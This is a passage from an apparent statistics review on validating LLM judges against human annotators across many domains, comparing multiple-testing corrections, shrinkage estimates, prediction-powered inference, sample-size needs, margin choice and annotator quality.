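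Closed testing tests, for every possible set of domains (31 in the example), the hypothesis that the judge deserves to pass in none of them. It rejects the hypothesis for a set only if the tests also reject the hypothesis for every larger set that contains it. To bound the number of false passes in a chosen set, the researcher finds its largest subset whose hypothesis was not rejected. The size of that subset is the upper bound on false passes, and subtracting it from the size of the chosen set gives the lower bound on true passes.

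All these bounds hold at once because their validity depends on a single test, the one for the set of all domains where the judge truly should not pass. That test wrongly rejects with probability at most 5%. When it does not reject, closed testing cannot reject any subset of those domains, so every bound is correct. The researcher may therefore look at all the bounds before picking whichever set of domains seems most useful. *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) points out that the guarantee also covers a report on several sets.

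Assuming that the domains are independent and using Fisher's method for each set, the example gives:

| Chosen domains | Number that deserve a pass, at least |
|---|---|
| A and B | 2 |
| A, B and C | 2 |
| C and D | 1 |
| A, B, C and D | 3 |
| D and E | 0 |
| All five | 3 |

The judge deserves to pass in A, in B, and in at least one of C and D, which accounts for the third pass found by Fisher's bound. C can't be named on its own because the combined p-value for C and E is 0.060. The combined p-value for C and D is 0.010, and adding E raises it only to 0.026, so closed testing rejects the hypothesis that the judge deserves to pass in neither C nor D.

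The same approach can bound the number of real wins among single comparisons. Pooled BH credited the judge with 11 wins in the example table. Closed testing with Simes' method guarantees, with 95% confidence, that at least six of them are real. Holm's method, which makes no assumption about dependence, finds the same six among the 15 p-values. The other five may well be real too, but the evidence for them doesn't meet this stricter standard.

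Goeman and Solari illustrate the freedom to choose with 16 possible side effects of a drug, whose p-values ranged from 0.02 to 0.50. BH rejected nothing. A researcher who noticed that three of the smaller p-values concerned the digestive system could still conclude that the drug caused at least one of those three problems. The researcher could also conclude that at least five of the ten side effects with the smallest p-values were real. Both conclusions assume that the tests are independent, which Goeman and Solari acknowledge is debatable for side effects.

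Choosing after seeing the data usually gives a weaker bound than choosing in advance. In another of their examples, a standard selection procedure picked four of ten body measurements as predictors of men's weight. Closed testing could guarantee that at least one of the four was relevant. If the researchers had named the same four in advance, it would have guaranteed at least two. A clinic that already knows which domains it needs should therefore specify them before the validation and compute the bound for those alone.

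Researchers are free to choose the domains, but they don't have the same freedom with the method of combining p-values. Heller warns that the confidence level may no longer hold if a researcher tries several methods and keeps the best result, for example by switching from Bonferroni to Fisher because it raises the bound from "at least two" domains to "at least three". Heller suggests setting aside a small part of the data for such decisions, perhaps 15 subjects out of 100, and computing the bound on the rest.

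## The case against a joint correction: separate verdicts and estimates

A joint correction makes sense only if the results from different domains belong together, and many researchers think they usually don't. A clinic that wants an LLM judge to assess the colour of skin lesions will act only on the result for that task. It is hard to see why that result should count for less because the same study covered restaurant reviews.

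### One decision per domain

Kenneth Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*, made the best-known version of this objection in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). A correction reduces false positives, but it also makes researchers miss more real effects. This tradeoff is usually justified by a "universal null hypothesis" that chance explains whatever researchers observe. Rothman thought this contradicted the basic premise of empirical research, that nature follows regular laws, and that scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) calls his objection the clearest.

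Perneger argued in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* (1998) that the main weakness of a correction is that the meaning of a finding depends on how many other tests the researcher ran. Suppose a judge is good enough in one domain, and the test there has 80% power at the 0.05 level. If the study covers 20 domains and uses Bonferroni, the power in that domain falls to about 37%, although the judge, the annotators and the items are unchanged. BH loses less power, but its verdicts also depend on other domains. Pooled BH passed the judge in D only because the judge had done well in A, B and C.

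Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, explains which claims need a correction. In his example, a psychologist tests whether men and women differ in their attitudes to biology (p = 0.011), chemistry (p = 0.979) and physics (p = 0.150). The claim "they differ on at least one science" has three chances to be wrong. At the 0.05 level its error rate is 14.3% if the tests are independent, so it needs a correction. The claim "they differ on biology" depends only on the biology test, so its error rate is 5% however many other tests the psychologist runs. A researcher who corrects for all three tests but makes only separate claims about each science loses power unnecessarily.

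For a judge, this argument supports comparing each domain's own p-value with 0.05. In the example table, the judge then passes in A, B and C. The verdict on C no longer changes when the researcher drops E from the study, as it did under BY. D still fails, with a p-value of 0.07. That p-value includes a correction within the domain, which the researcher still needs because a pass in a domain depends on three tests.

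Rubin goes further and holds that a corrected test supports only the joint claim, not claims about single hypotheses. This is wrong for Bonferroni and Holm. Frane points out in a reply to Rothman and Perneger that Bonferroni and many similar methods limit the chance of any false rejection whichever null hypotheses are true, so a researcher can name each hypothesis they reject. Goeman (2022), in *Review of: "When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing"*, finds another problem in an earlier paper by Rubin. If the judge's only small p-value is 0.03, in one of five domains, Rubin's rule allows the researcher to claim that the judge passes in that domain but not that it passes in at least one of the five, although the second claim follows from the first.

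These replies don't affect Rubin's main point. If a dermatologist decides in advance to look only at the result for lesion colour, the chance of a false pass there is at most 5%, whatever else is in the study.

Rothman's advice to follow uncertain leads is less suited to validating judges. In epidemiology, a doubtful association usually leads to more research, which may show that it was a mistake. But when a judge passes, the researcher usually stops collecting human labels, so a false pass may go unnoticed for a long time.

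### One verdict per dataset in the AltRA-Test

Omar and colleagues don't correct their results across domains. Their AltRA-Test, published in November 2026, gives a single verdict for each dataset, whereas the alt-test gives one p-value per annotator. They designed it for datasets in which different people label different items. Eleven of their 20 datasets were like this or failed to meet the requirements of earlier tests for another reason.

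The test compares the agreement of a human panel with that of a panel that includes the judge:

1. Draw a random sample of items with replacement, as many as the dataset contains.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels at random.
3. Make a second copy of these labels in which the judge's label replaces one of the three.
4. Compute the agreement in both sets, using a standard measure called Krippendorff's alpha.
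5. Subtract the human agreement from the mixed agreement and add the margin.

Omar and colleagues repeat this 300 times. The judge passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above zero, which means the loss of agreement stayed within the margin in about 95% of the repetitions.

The margin depends on how much the people disagree. If R is the agreement of the human panel,

margin = 0.1 × (1 − R).

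On Loneliness, where R is 0.90, the judge is allowed to lower the agreement by only 0.01. On DICES-350, a set of conversations rated for safety, R is 0.20 and the judge is allowed to lower the agreement by 0.08. In simulations with 200 items, judges that made fewer errors than the people passed 98% of the time, and those that made more passed about 1% of the time.

This design reduces the number of tests. DICES-350 has 123 annotators, so the alt-test produces 123 p-values for each judge, while the AltRA-Test produces one verdict. On the nine datasets where both tests could be used, they gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases. They passed similar numbers of judges overall, but on the irony dataset the AltRA-Test passed nine judges and the alt-test passed none.

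In the paper and its appendices, Omar and colleagues don't correct for the number of pairings of judge and dataset, so the 71 passes out of 201 are all uncorrected results at the 0.05 level. They report each verdict separately, as most researchers do, and don't argue against such a correction.

Section 3's estimate that chance accounts for up to ten of the 71 passes (14%) is too pessimistic. It covered the worst case, in which all 201 pairings should have failed. But if only ten passes are false, the other 61 are correct, so at most 140 pairings should have failed. Five percent of 140 is seven, or about 10% of the passes. The true number is probably lower still, because only a judge exactly at the margin has a 5% chance of a false pass, and most bad judges are well beyond it. Omar and colleagues could check the verdicts on the image dataset CIFAR-10H, which has an answer key. None of the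 36 combinations of model and prompt that were less accurate than the average annotator passed.

A multiple testing correction can't fix every doubtful pass. When human agreement is close to zero, the margin is so wide that a judge can pass by guessing. In simulations with agreement below 0.05, a judge that gave random labels passed 62% to 92% of the time. Two of the 20 real datasets had agreement that low, which is why Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

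A researcher can approximate the p-values that BH requires for these results by using the share of repetitions in which the result was zero or below. With 300 repetitions, the smallest p-value above zero is 1/300, or 0.0033. With 201 tests, BH could reject a hypothesis with that p-value only if at least 14 p-values were that small. Bonferroni's threshold would be 0.00025, and measuring a p-value that small takes at least 4,000 repetitions.

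### Requiring a pass in every domain

Some users need a judge that works in all domains. For example, a company that wants to rate the safety of conversations on behalf of the whole public might require the judge to pass in every demographic group. This rule needs no correction to limit the risk of a false certification. If the judge is unacceptable in at least one group, it can be certified only if it falsely passes in that group, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Requiring it to pass in the other groups too can only make certification less likely, so the limit holds for any number of groups and any dependence between them.

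The cost is a loss of power. Suppose a judge is good enough in all 13 groups and has a 90% chance of passing in each. If the results are independent, it passes in all 13 with probability

0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25.

To raise that to 90%, the researcher would need about 99.2% power in each group, which takes nearly twice as many items.

Omar and colleagues tried this rule on the 13 demographic groups in DICES-350. With their best prompts, four judges passed when tested against all annotators together, but only Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, passed in every group. Gemini-3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only in the Latinx group, while GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

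Omar and colleagues conclude that the group-by-group test revealed a misalignment that the pooled test had averaged out. They may be right, since three judges failed in the same group. But the results were only slightly below zero, and a good judge tested with 90% power in each of the 13 groups would still fail in 1.3 of them on average. Latinx annotators also agreed with one another more than any other group did (0.25), so their margin was the narrowest. The three failures are not independent evidence, because the judges were tested on the same conversations and against the same 22 annotators.

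The 25% figure is probably too low for this dataset. Every annotator belongs to four of the groups, and all of them rated the same conversations, so a judge that passes in one group is more likely to pass in the others.

The rule limits false positives only for the claim that one particular judge passes in every group. Omar and colleagues advise researchers to account for multiple comparisons when drawing conclusions about individual groups. Testing several judges also brings back the multiple-comparisons problem. Suppose 11 judges are each exactly at the margin in one group and excellent in the rest. If the tests are independent, the chance of falsely certifying at least one judge is 43%.

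### Estimates in place of verdicts

Another objection is that the researcher should not issue verdicts at all. In the example table, the judge fails in both D and E on the domain p-values, although a p-value of 0.07 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.6. Reporting an estimate with an interval for each domain would show this difference.

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, combine this view with a different way to handle many comparisons. They fit a multilevel model, which treats the true values in different groups as draws from a common distribution. The model estimates how much the groups really differ and pulls each group's estimate towards the overall mean. For groups with equal standard errors, the new estimate is

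mean + w × (group's own estimate − mean), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here σ is the standard error of a group's own estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true values across groups. If the groups barely differ, w is close to 0 and the model removes most of the apparent differences between them. If they differ greatly, w is close to 1 and the estimates hardly change. A correction such as Bonferroni leaves every estimate unchanged and widens the intervals instead.

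Gelman and colleagues tested this in simulations based on an experiment in which eight schools coached students for a college entrance exam. They gave the schools true effects that differed only slightly and compared all 28 pairs of schools, then repeated this with larger differences.

| True differences between schools | Method | Comparisons that were significant | Of those, correct about which school did better |
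|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Separate estimates | 7% | 63% |
| Small | Multilevel model | 0.5% | 89% |
| Larger | Separate estimates | 12% | 86% |
| Larger | Multilevel model | 3% | 96% |

When the differences between groups were small, separate estimates produced at least one significant comparison in 47% of the simulations, while the multilevel model did so in 5%. The model had in effect corrected for multiple comparisons. When groups clearly differ, it can also be less strict than a standard correction. In a comparison of US states' average mathematics scores, it supported more claims with confidence than an FDR correction did.

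Part of their argument does not apply to judges. They object to focusing on type I errors because an effect is almost never exactly zero, so the usual null hypothesis is false before anyone collects data. They would rather guard against errors of sign, such as calling a harmful treatment helpful. But the alt-test's null hypothesis is that the judge is worse than the annotator by at least the margin, which is often true. Falsely rejecting it puts the judge on the wrong side of the margin, which is the kind of error they want to guard against.

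The example table shows what shrinkage would do to the five domains. If each of the 15 tests used 100 items, a margin of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, as in the worked comparison in section 2, the p-values imply how far each annotator was ahead of the judge. The average over the three annotators in a domain has a standard error of about 0.05 if the comparisons are moderately correlated. These averages have a standard deviation of 0.06 across domains, mostly from sampling error. This leaves about 0.03 for τ, so w is about 0.3.

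| Domain | Annotators' average lead | 95% upper limit | Lead after shrinkage | 95% upper limit after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| E | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Shrinkage makes the researcher more cautious about differences between domains. The gap between A and E is 2.2 standard errors before shrinkage and 1.2 after, so the data no longer clearly show that the judge does worse in E.

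But shrinkage makes the researcher less cautious about the margin. The upper limit for E falls from 0.24 to 0.16, and the judge now seems acceptable in a domain where it failed under every correction, because of its good results in A, B and C. Perneger objected to this same influence from other domains, and it is stronger here than under pooled BH. If the judge were bad in most domains, shrinkage would instead pull a lucky result back towards failure.

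How much to trust the result for E depends on τ, which can't be estimated well from five domains. If τ were 0.1, the upper limit for E would be about 0.22, and it would again be impossible to conclude that the judge is within the margin. A full Bayesian analysis averages over the plausible values of τ, but with so few domains its result depends on the researcher's prior for τ.

The model also assumes that nobody had reason to expect better results in one domain than in another. Judges tend to do well on restaurant reviews and badly on irony, so a researcher who shrinks both towards a common mean ignores what they know about the tasks. Gelman and colleagues recommend adding such knowledge to the model, for instance by letting the mean depend on the type of task. They admit that this becomes difficult with complicated structures, such as a study with five outcomes, three treatments, two sexes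 and four racial groups. They would not treat its 120 combinations as interchangeable.

Researchers sometimes cite this work to justify skipping a correction when their own model does not replace it. *Generics in science communication* (2026) applies no further correction because the study was preregistered and its multilevel models include random effects for participants and for the conclusions they rated. These random effects shrink the estimates for individual participants and conclusions, but not ordinary fixed effects, such as an average difference between two types of respondent. In a judge study, the argument would work only if the domains themselves were random effects.

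### Correcting the judge's scores

A researcher may not need to decide whether the judge can replace people. If the aim is to measure something, such as the average quality of a chatbot's answers in each domain, they can keep some human labels and use them to correct the judge's errors. Prediction-powered inference does this. In its simplest form, the corrected average is

judge's average on all items + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled items.

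Suppose a judge gives 1,000 answers an average score of 4.2 out of 5. People score 50 of the same answers, and the judge's scores on those 50 are 0.4 higher on average. The corrected average is 3.8. The interval around it includes the uncertainty from having only 50 human labels, so a poor judge leads to a wide interval instead of a wrong answer. This requires the 50 answers to be a random sample of the 1,000.

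Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, applies the method to nine common hypothesis tests in a free Python package called evalstats. He warns researchers never to run tests directly on a judge's raw scores, even if the judge agrees well with people. In his simulations, for many of the usual agreement measures, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect." He describes a real judge with "substantial agreement" that would have led a researcher to publish a false finding.

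A likely explanation is that a judge with high agreement can have little random error but still have a small systematic error. Suppose a judge favours one of two equally good chatbots by 0.1 points, and the researcher compares them on 100 items. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the false advantage is only 0.7 standard errors and would usually go undetected. If a more consistent judge reduces the standard deviation to 0.3, the same bias is 3.3 standard errors and looks highly significant.

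The alt-test allows a judge to be somewhat worse than an annotator, and a judge within that margin can still be biased towards one system. This is a problem for anyone who uses a passing judge's scores as if they were human. Correcting for many domains doesn't help, because the bias is present even when none of the passes is a false discovery.

Prediction-powered inference needs a small number of human labels in each domain. The evalstats package reports no statistics with fewer than 15 labels, so 20 domains require at least 300. The judge must also agree reasonably well with humans. Arawjo suggests a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between judge and human scores, and he considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use.

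Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose another correction for verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect". They use human labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and its specificity (the share of incorrect answers it rejects). The corrected share of correct answers is

(share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

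If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 60% of the answers, the estimated share of correct answers is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 50%. The formula still works when the labelled sample has a different share of correct answers from the test set, so a researcher could in principle reuse one set of labels in several domains. But the judge would need the same sensitivity and specificity in all of them, and judges often do much worse in some domains than in others.

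Neither correction guarantees that the judge is worth using. Lee and colleagues calculated when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, no judge they examined was yet accurate enough to fall in the region that most favours the judge, although stronger judges came closer.

Arawjo prefers estimates and intervals to p-values but still corrects for multiple comparisons. When a user compares several models, evalstats widens the intervals so that they hold jointly. A user who reports estimates and then picks out the largest difference still needs this correction.

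### Readers who see only the successes

Rubin's argument works for the dermatologist who chose a domain in advance, but many readers choose a domain because a study reports that the judge passed there. Suppose a company tests its judge in 20 domains, with one test at the 0.05 level in each. The judge is good enough in four domains, where each test has 80% power, and exactly at the margin in the other 16. On average, the company will find 3.2 real passes and 0.8 false ones. If it advertises only the domains where the judge passed, about one in five of those will be a false pass.

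As Rubin maintains, each test still has a 5% error rate, which is the chance that the judge passes in a domain where it should fail. A customer who reads the advertisement needs to know the chance that the judge should have failed in a domain where it passed, which depends on how many bad domains the company tested and left out. BH limits the average share of such mistakes among the domains that passed, so it suits this customer better than 20 separate tests.

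Goeman makes a similar point about a cartoon in which scientists test whether any of 20 colours of jelly bean causes acne. With no correction, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% if no colour causes acne, and still 60% if two colours do. The concern about false positives therefore doesn't depend on the universal null hypothesis that Rothman rejected. The newspaper in the cartoon reports only the one significant colour. Goeman thinks uncorrected tests can be defended only if the researcher presents all the results side by side, with equal emphasis.

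Selection affects intervals as well. In the company's 20 domains, each 95% upper limit for the annotators' lead has a 5% chance of being too low, so on average one of the 20 is wrong. The true lead never exceeds the margin in this example, so a limit that is too low always gives a pass. The company therefore advertises every wrong limit, and with four passes on average, about a quarter of the limits it advertises are wrong. If the multilevel model correctly describes how the domains vary, its estimates remain valid after the company picks the best ones, because the model has already pulled extreme results towards the mean. The company would still have to fit the model to all 20 domains, including those it doesn't advertise.

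Separate verdicts are least suitable when the main result is a total. Nobody will use all 201 pairings of judge and dataset in Omar and colleagues' study, but readers who want to know how often current models can replace annotators will look at how many pairings passed. That total is 71, and any false pass inflates it.

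## What a failed domain means: sample size, margin and annotator quality

A judge can fail a domain because it is worse than the annotators by more than the margin, or because the researcher had too few labels to show that it isn't. A count of passes doesn't distinguish between these failures. Every correction for multiple testing lowers the p-value threshold for a win, which makes failures from too few labels more common.

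A researcher can tell these failures apart by looking at the annotator's estimated lead over the judge and the interval around it. Suppose again that each p-value in the example table comes from 100 items, with a margin of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6. In domain D, the p-value of 0.2 for annotator 3 corresponds to a lead of 0.15, with a 90% interval from 0.05 to 0.25. The largest p-value in the table, 0.6 in domain E, corresponds to a lead of 0.22, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.31. Both intervals include leads smaller than 0.2, so neither result shows that the judge is unacceptable. To show that, the whole interval would have to lie above the margin, as it clearly does in section 2's example of GPT-4o on the borders of skin lesions.

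### How many items a comparison needs

The number of items needed for one comparison is approximately

n = ((z₁ + z₂) × s / (ε − L))².

Here s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, ε is the margin and L is the annotator's true lead. z₁ depends on the p-value threshold (1.64 for 0.05) and z₂ on the power (0.84 for 80%). The table is for a judge exactly as good as the annotator (L = 0), with s = 0.6 and ε = 0.15. It shows how many items the judge needs for an 80% chance of a win at the p-value thresholds that apply to five domains with three annotators each.

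| p-value needed for a win | Where the threshold applies | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No correction, or pooled BH at its most lenient | 99 |
| 0.025 | BH on domain p-values, at its most lenient | 126 |
| 0.0151 | Pooled BY, at its most lenient | 145 |
| 0.005 | BH on domain p-values, at its strictest | 187 |
| 0.0033 | Bonferroni, or pooled BH at its strictest | 203 |
| 0.0010 | Pooled BY, at its strictest | 248 |

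A researcher who plans for 99 items and then applies pooled BY has between 28% and 63% power instead of 80%, depending on the results in the other domains. If the judge wins in nearly every domain, the lenient threshold applies. If it is good in only one, all three of its p-values there must be below about 0.003, which requires about 206 items per annotator.

These numbers are also optimistic because they assume that the judge is as good as the annotator. A judge that trails by 0.05 is still well within the margin, but it needs 223 items without correction and 557 at BY's strictest threshold. One that trails by 0.10 needs 891 even without correction. The required sample size also depends on how many items are ties. The variance of the differences is the share of items that aren't ties minus the square of the lead, so a standard deviation of 0.6 means that about 36% of the items have a winner.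 If every item had a winner, the standard deviation would be 1 and the required sample would rise from 99 items to 275.

Calderon and colleagues studied the same question with real labels. For the best judge on each dataset, they repeatedly drew three annotators and a given number of items. At a margin of 0.2, the judge usually started to pass before 100 items, and on half of the datasets before 50. At a margin of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150 items. On three datasets (LGBTeen, MT-Bench and SummEval) it never passed at 0.1, however many items they drew.

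Under the formula, halving the margin should quadruple the number of items needed for a judge level with the annotators. We would expect the number only to double for a judge already about 0.14 ahead, which is plausible for the best of six models. A researcher with an average judge should expect to need more items. In the paper's simulations, a judge exactly as noisy as the annotators passed at a margin of 0.2 with fewer than 50 items, but did not pass at margins below 0.1 even with 200. Both analyses correct across only three annotators at a time, so correcting across 15 comparisons requires even more items.

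Their main results show how easily a judge can look bad when it is tested on too few items. The next table compares winning rates on the full datasets with average winning rates over random draws of three annotators and 100 items.

| Judge and dataset | Winning rate, full data | Winning rate, 100 items | ρ, full data | ρ, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, LGBTeen | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
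| GPT-4o-mini, 10K Prompts | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, 10K Prompts | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o, word associations | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

All four judges pass on the full data. The advantage probability ρ hardly changes when the sample shrinks, so the judges are about as close to the annotators as before, but their winning rates fall sharply. On LGBTeen, GPT-4o-mini could have passed in at most 15% of the draws, because a pass requires a winning rate of at least 2/3 and the average was 0.10. Using fewer annotators also changes the reference group, which may explain part of the drop.

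### Many annotators with few items each

The most extreme case is the persuasion study in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, in which 288 people each read ten pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics and chose the more persuasive argument in each pair. *STATe-of-Thoughts* calls the individual tests "severely underpowered" and the winning rate uninformative. BY rejects nothing here unless at least 36 annotators reach the smallest possible p-value (section 3). An annotator reaches it only if the judge is at least as close to the other participants as the annotator is on all ten pairs. Even 36 wins would give the judge a winning rate of only 0.125, and it needs 144 wins to pass.

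The researchers instead reported a ρ of 0.841, which is hard to interpret without a baseline because people often disagreed. Two participants chose the same argument only 56% of the time, and on average 65% of participants sided with the majority. A judge that flipped a coin would lose to a participant only when the coin landed on the minority's choice and the participant was in the majority. That happens about 0.5 × 0.65 = 33% of the time, so the coin's ρ would be about 0.67. A ρ of 0.841 is therefore roughly halfway between guessing and always choosing the majority's favourite.

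This estimate is less precise than 288 annotators would suggest, because they all rated pairs from the same pool of 50. The judge agreed with the majority on 36 of the 50 pairs, or 72%, with a 95% interval from about 58% to 83%. With the same 2,880 judgements, 28 people could have rated 100 pairs each. But measuring persuasiveness means studying the public, which requires many participants who each do a little. The alt-test is the wrong tool for such a study. Omar and colleagues designed their test so that it doesn't need one p-value per annotator, and about 100 items are often enough for it.

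Calderon and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for small item counts. If two groups of annotators labelled different items, the researcher can pair a person from each group and treat the two as one annotator with twice as many items. The researcher should form several pairings and average the winning rates. They don't consider this ideal, because mixing two people's habits can increase the variance and make the judge fail. It also changes the claim, since a judge that passes has beaten a composite annotator rather than a person.

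### How the margin changes the count

The margin can affect the number of passes as much as the correction does. Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four judges and found that it matters mostly between 0.05 and 0.3. Above 0.3, the only failures were on SummEval and by Gemini-1.5 Pro on KiloGram. Below 0.05, every judge failed on every task except predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews.

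The example table shows how much can change within that range. We can recompute the 15 p-values for other margins, keeping the same 100 items and estimated leads.

| Margin | Domains passed under pooled BH | Domains passed under pooled BY |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| 0.20 | A, B, C, D | A, B |
| 0.15 | A | None |
| 0.10 | None | None |

A researcher who reports "4 of 5" at a margin of 0.2 would have reported "1 of 5" at 0.15 with the same labels and the same correction. No FDR procedure protects against choosing the margin after seeing the results, so the researcher has to choose it beforehand.

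The rule of thumb from section 2 is a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Calderon and colleagues say the choice should also reflect the consequences of a wrong label and how central the judge's labels are to the study. They recommend a smaller margin when annotators agree poorly with one another, whichever group they belong to.

If a researcher follows this advice in a study that mixes annotator types, the domains will have different standards. Suppose a judge trails every annotator by 0.05 in three domains, with 100 items in each and no correction. Its chance of winning a comparison is 80% in the domain labelled by experts, 51% in the one labelled by skilled annotators and 21% in the one labelled by crowdworkers. Yet the judge is equally good and, by the researcher's own definition, acceptable in all three. To give it an 80% chance in each, the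 researcher would need 99 items per expert, 223 per skilled annotator and 891 per crowdworker, although crowd labels are the cheapest to buy.

Unequal item counts distort the comparison in the same way. SummEval and MT-Bench both have expert annotators and a margin of 0.2, but each SummEval expert gave 6,400 ratings and each MT-Bench expert labelled only about 82 items. If the standard deviation were 0.6 in both and the items were independent, a judge that trailed each expert by 0.15 would win almost every comparison on SummEval but only 19% of those on MT-Bench.

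Published passes are even harder to combine, because they can rest on different margins. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from law exams, used a margin of 0 to compare a judge that combines several models with three legal experts. The judge passed by beating all three, meaning it was significantly closer to the other two experts than each expert was. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) used a margin of 0.1, with three graduate students and 120 questions, and its judge passed by beating two of the three. Graduate students might otherwise count as skilled annotators, but the researchers chose 0.1 because checking a model's answer against the correct one takes little expertise. Reporting "passes in 2 of 2 domains" would hide that the first result supports the claim that the judge is better than an expert, while the second supports only the claim that it is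 less than 0.1 worse than most of the students.

### Skewed labels

Validation can fail a good judge, but it can also pass a bad one without any false rejection. This happens when the bad judge meets the test's standard. No correction will catch it, because corrections guard against p-values that are small by luck.

The clearest example is Mistral-v3's pass in section 2 on SummEval's consistency scores, 89% of which were 5s. Consider a judge that always answers 5 and an annotator who always matches the majority. The annotator is closer on 11% of the summaries and the rest are ties, so the annotator leads by only 0.11, which is within the expert margin of 0.2. About 75 summaries would give this useless judge an 80% chance of a win at the 0.05 level, and collecting more would only raise that chance.

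The weighting of Calderon and colleagues that section 2 mentioned removes this advantage. When the researcher compares the judge with annotator 1, the steps are:

1. Find the majority label of the other annotators for each item. Leaving out annotator 1 keeps that person's own labels from affecting the weights.
2. Give each item a weight of 1 divided by the share of items with that majority label. In SummEval, a summary with a majority score of 5 gets 1/0.89, or about 1.1, and one with a score of 1 gets 1/0.02, or 50.
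3. Compute both advantage probabilities as weighted averages, and run the t-test with a weighted standard deviation and a smaller effective sample size.

Now each label that occurs has the same total weight. The experts' majority scores on consistency were 1, 2, 3 or 5, so the judge that always answers 5 ties with the annotator on a quarter of the weight and loses on the rest. The annotator's lead rises from 0.11 to 0.75, and the judge fails.

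This weighting reduces power. In a sample of 100 such summaries, the two with a score of 1 carry a quarter of the total weight, so one unusual summary could decide the result. The effective sample size falls to about 14 (section 2). Even all 1,600 summaries have an effective sample size of only about 220, and a researcher who wants the equivalent of 100 balanced items needs about 720. A domain with skewed labels may therefore go from an undeserved pass to a failure that is weak evidence about the judge. A researcher who can't collect that many items should at least report how often the judge uses each label, which would have exposed Mistral-v3 immediately.

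### Weak annotators

Annotators who make many mistakes are easy for a judge to beat, and Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could recruit them on purpose to help a judge pass the test. Calderon and colleagues also say that disagreement among annotators makes a judge less likely to pass. A simple case shows that both can be true.

Take yes-or-no labels with equally common answers and three annotators who are each right with probability a, independently of one another. The judge is right with probability b. The judge and the left-out annotator can get different scores only when the other two annotators agree. If those two are both right, which has probability a², the more accurate side tends to win. If they are both wrong, which has probability (1 − a)², the more accurate side tends to lose. The annotator's lead is therefore

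(a − b) × (a² − (1 − a)²) = (a − b) × (2a − 1).

The factor 2a − 1 shrinks the difference in accuracy, especially when the annotators are less accurate. With annotators who are right 95% of the time, a judge that is 20 points less accurate trails by a measured 0.18. With annotators who are right 70% of the time, it trails by only 0.08, although it is now no more accurate than chance. The shrinkage also makes a strict margin harder for a good judge to meet. A perfect judge is 30 points more accurate than the 70% annotators but leads them by only 0.12.

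In this case, the annotators' lead over a coin-flipping judge is exactly half their chance-corrected agreement. The coin is therefore within a margin of 0.2 when that agreement is below 0.4, and within a margin of 0.1 when it is below 0.2. If the annotators are right 70% of the time, the coin has an 80% chance of beating any one of them with about 122 items at a margin of 0.2, but needs more than 4,000 items for the same chance at a margin of 0.1. This supports the advice of Calderon and colleagues to always report agreement among the annotators and, if it is low, to use more items and a margin of at most 0.1.

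In their simulations, adding label categories also made it easier for the judge to pass when agreement was 0.4 or lower. The judge and the left-out annotator often both chose labels that neither of the other two annotators had chosen, and the test counts that as a tie. They recommend also reporting the judge's accuracy against the majority label, which gives no credit for such ties.

Shared mistakes are harder to detect because they raise agreement. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators who often chose the same wrong label when they made an error. If the judge did not share this bias, the alt-test with a margin of 0.1 passed judges noisier than the annotators 18% of the time, compared with 1% when the judge did share it. Some of those passes may have been correct, because a noisier judge can still be more accurate. The simulation defines noise as the chance of replacing the true label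 with another draw, and the judge's random draw is sometimes the true label, while the annotators' shared wrong label never is. A judge with a noise level of 0.5 therefore labels about 70% of items correctly, compared with about 68% for biased annotators with a level of 0.4.

If only some annotators are weak, the researcher can give every annotator a quality score, for example from a qualifying test. Calderon and colleagues use these scores to weight both the reference labels and the winning rate. Suppose a senior dermatologist has a score of 3 and two interns have 1 each. A judge that beats only the interns has a weighted winning rate of 2/5 and fails, whereas without the weights it would have passed with 2/3. However, BH and BY still limit the unweighted share of false wins, and a single false win against the dermatologist is now enough for a pass, with a winning rate of 3/5.

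### Hundreds of domains

Validating a judge across hundreds of domains is expensive. With 300 domains, three annotators per domain and 100 items per annotator, the researcher needs 90,000 labels. Even that may be too few, because pooled BY over 900 comparisons raises the requirement in the earlier table to between about 175 and 430 items per annotator. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators per domain may be impractical at this scale. They call the problem an open challenge and suggest testing a sample of representative domains, but they don't say how to choose the sample or what a researcher may conclude from it.

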